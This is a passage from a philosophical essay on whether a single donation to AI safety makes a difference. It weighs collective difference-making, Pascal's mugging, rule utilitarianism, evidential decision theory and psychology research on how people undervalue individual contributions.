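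Kosonen thinks the No Difference Argument against AI giving fails whether or not collective difference-making is right. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bounds, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which she considers far too high to ignore. If collective difference-making is right, donors can't ignore their share. If it is wrong, following the rule for ignoring small chances would let the asteroid hit, which is a reason to reject the rule.

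Collective difference-making has an odd consequence, though. An operator with the only system in the world has a one in 10 million chance of saving everybody from the asteroid. If 50 million others are also firing, her shot matters only if all of theirs miss, so her chance of making the difference falls to about one in 1.5 billion. Yet the version that adds up everybody's chances allows her to ignore the asteroid when she is alone and requires her to fire when the others do, even though her shot is then less likely to matter.

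Kosonen notes the underlying problem that what a person should do depends on the choices distant people face. A critic of AI giving could fairly say that this makes the principle look ad hoc, but the principle is a fix for the critic's own rule of ignoring small chances. Someone who never ignored small chances would fire in both cases, since even a one in 1.5 billion chance of saving 8.2 billion people is worth more than five lives.

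### A million gifts and a million wallets

A commenter on Thornley's post about God's coin used the same idea against the mugging comparison. Suppose there are a bajillion actions instead of one offer, and each action requires a sacrifice and adds one chance in a bajillion of sending everybody to heaven. Anyone who refused each action because its chance was tiny would leave everybody in hell, when taking them all would have saved everybody for a comparatively small total sacrifice. The commenter argued that the worry about Pascal's mugging therefore doesn't apply if many small actions add up to a large change in the risk.

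The commenter is right that a tiny chance isn't enough to make something a mugging, but the new story differs importantly from Thornley's. The original stranger's claim that he can fix the coin is either true for everyone who pays him or false for all of them, so more payments don't make it more likely to be true. The table compares gifts to AI safety with payments to Bostrom's mugger, who has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise.

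| | Chance of success for one | Chance of success for a million |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 gifts to AI safety | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| Payments to the same mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | About 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Payments to a million unrelated muggers | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 billion |

Suppose a million gifts to AI safety cost $10 billion and together reduce AI risk by one percentage point. A million wallets handed to one Pascalian mugger would achieve no more than the first, because they all depend on whether the same story is true. Even a million muggers with unrelated stories would together offer a smaller chance of success than a single gift to AI safety.

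The central guess came from dividing an assumed percentage point among a million gifts, so multiplying it by a million only gives back the 1 in 100 in the first row and adds no new evidence. A sceptic who thinks $10 billion would achieve nothing has no reason to change his mind, but he can no longer object merely that one gift is small.

AI gifts can also fail together, either because the danger is unreal or because the methods that donors fund can't control powerful systems. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that safety work is effective, and that if it is, $10 billion in gifts halves a 10% risk. Together, the gifts still reduce the risk by an expected one percentage point (0.2 × 0.5 × 10%), although there is an 80% chance that all of them are useless. So the gifts differ from the wallets in how likely the assumption behind them is to be true, not in whether they succeed or fail independently.

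The probability that safety work is effective could be much lower than 20% without making the joint effort negligible. With the other figures unchanged, it would have to be below 1 in 50,000 for the million gifts together to have less than a one in a million chance of success. Few people who have looked at the field are that pessimistic. But if the field's work does more harm than good, a million gifts do a million times as much harm as one.

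The last of the million gifts would also do less than the first. If each doubling of the field's yearly budget removes the same amount of risk, as assumed earlier, the first $10,000 has about one chance in 34 million of preventing a catastrophe and the last has one in 220 million. The last gift still saves about 37 lives in expectation, 15 times what bednets would save. But a donor shouldn't assume her gift has the average effect without asking how many other donors have already given. At most, collective difference-making means that she shouldn't ignore her own chance of preventing a catastrophe, but it doesn't increase that chance.

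### Who belongs to the group

The donor needs to know whose chances to add up. Kosonen asks whether the group includes children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI systems. One suggestion is to count only those engaged in a common project. This excludes the aliens, but it can create new dilemmas involving those left out. Suppose every inhabited planet faces its own asteroid and has one unreliable defence system. If each planet ignores the others, none fires and all are hit. Some would probably survive if each counted the others, but people on Earth would then need to know how many inhabited planets there are before deciding whether to defend themselves.

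Judging contributions as part of a very broad group might prevent anyone from ever ignoring a small chance. Suppose a researcher's project lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10²⁰. A threshold should exclude the project when it is judged alone, but it easily passes as part of "everything people do to reduce existential risk" because of other people's work. The donor's $10,000 needs a better justification than belonging to such a group. It has one if it funds the same sort of work as the rest of the $10 billion and contributes roughly its share of the effect, but that justification rests mostly on the donation's own estimated effect.

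The donor also can't commit a million strangers to giving the way a driver can commit herself to wearing a seatbelt on later trips. This is a serious objection to giving as though everybody else will join in, but her estimate doesn't assume they will. She estimates what one more gift adds, given what other people actually give.

Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that whether people have a duty to contribute should depend on what others are disposed to do. They have this duty only if the prospect of joint success is good enough, and how good it has to be depends on what is at stake. Shoppers who have searched a mall for an hour for a lost teddy bear may stop, but if they are looking for a lost child, they should go on even if the chance of finding her is no better.

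This counts against critics who use one threshold for everything, since the threshold should be much lower when 8.2 billion lives are at stake. But Hindriks also requires that each person be able to raise the probability of success "to an appropriate extent", and a donor who raises it by one in 100 million might not meet that requirement. He thinks there can be a duty to recruit others when too few people are willing to help. For some donors, recruiting may be a better use of time than working out whether to give.

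### Rules, and evidence about other people

Collective probabilities are a particular problem for utilitarians, who judge an act by what it changes. It is hard to see why a utilitarian should care that her gift belongs to a set of gifts with a good chance of success. Hindriks says his account is inconsistent with judging each act by its consequences. It is consistent with rule utilitarianism, on which people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted. Kosonen thinks such rules would presumably require the operators to fire at the asteroid and donors to reduce existential risk.

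The second is less clear than the first. Everybody can fire at an asteroid, but if 100 million households each gave $10,000 to AI safety, the field would receive $1 trillion, most of which it couldn't use. The best rule would have to be something like "give to AI safety until the next dollar does more good elsewhere". To follow that rule, a donor must again estimate what her own gift adds.

Evidential decision theory instead favors the act that gives the best evidence that things will go well, whether or not the act causes them to. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* illustrates this with two prisoners choosing separately. Each gains $1,000 by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and $1 million if the other stays silent. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, a prisoner who wants money should betray the other. Under evidential decision theory,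 he should stay silent if there is more than a 50.05% chance that the two will choose alike, because his silence is then strong enough evidence that the other will stay silent too.

The paper extends this to voters in safe states. A vote for the better candidate in New Jersey almost certainly can't decide the presidency, but it may be evidence that similar people in swing states are voting for her too. But whatever brings out her supporters may also bring out her opponents. The paper is right that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, though they could largely cancel. It also accepts that someone who has always voted for the loser might have to vote for the worse candidate. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory, since the vote would do nothing to help the candidate that voter prefers.

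If the donor accepts evidential decision theory, she can treat her choice as evidence of what people who think like her will do. Suppose her decision to give indicates that 100 such gifts will be made, including hers. Together they have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is just enough to pass a one-in-a-million threshold. A hundred gifts to AI safety save 8,200 lives in expectation and a hundred gifts to bednets save 240, so the ratio is still 34 to one. The theory therefore matters mainly to a donor who would otherwise ignore her chance of preventing a catastrophe because it is so small.

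### Whether the donor gains a new reason

The same is true of the argument from joint effort as a whole. A million gifts that together have a 1% chance of saving 8.2 billion people save 82 million lives in expectation, or 82 per gift. A donor who maximises expected value already counts those 82 lives before considering the other 999,999 donors. If she then adds a share of the group's success, she counts the same lives twice.

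The argument is stronger against a critic who accepts the estimate but ignores small chances. Suppose a single philanthropist with $10 billion could either save about 2.4 million people with bednets, if nets stayed as cheap at that scale, or spend the money on a 1% chance of saving everybody. If the critic says she should take the 1% chance, and a million people then inherit her fortune in equal parts, he has to tell each of them to buy bednets because each share adds only a small chance. Yet they all want what she wanted, and the total is the same.

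He could avoid this by telling the philanthropist to buy bednets too. That position is consistent, and some people will find it attractive, since 2.4 million lives are a lot to give up for a bet with a 99% chance of failure. But a 1% chance is far above every threshold that Kosonen collects. His objection would then be to risking so many certain lives at all, and would have little to do with Pascalian bets.

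### Why one person seems not to matter

Greaves and MacAskill trusted their intuitions about what society should do more than their intuitions about what one donor should do. Psychologists have found a similar split in other people's judgments. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna et al., 2024) reports nine experiments in which people often thought that collective action was worthwhile but individual action was not, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. The pattern appeared in adults and children, and in individualist and collectivist populations. It also affected elected policymakers' judgments about policy and how lawyers and judges interpreted a climate lawsuit. The researchers conclude that people underestimate what one person achieves because they find it hard to appreciate an effect much smaller than the problem.

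*Does One Person Make a Difference?*, which appears to be a later version of the work, covers 13 experiments with 8,402 participants. A typical question is whether cleaner air is worth the inconvenience of walking to work instead of driving. People might say yes for 10,000 walkers and no for one, although both the benefit and the inconvenience are 10,000 times greater in the first case. Some experiments asked each participant about either one person or many, and others asked each participant about both. The effect also appeared when participants made real decisions about how others should spend bonus payments. It persisted when each additional person achieved less than the one before, which should have made the large group's effort seem less worthwhile.

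These results give a donor good reason to distrust the feeling that her gift is too small to matter, but they don't show which of the two judgments is mistaken. The later paper proposes that people respond more to the scale of the benefits than to the scale of the personal costs, because they can more easily compare the benefits with the size of the problem. If that is right, people may undervalue how much one walker improves the air, but they may also underestimate the total inconvenience to 10,000 walkers. Applied to AI safety, the first mistake would make a $10,000 gift seem less effective than it is, and the second would make people too quick to approve of spending $10 billion that could have saved more than two million children.
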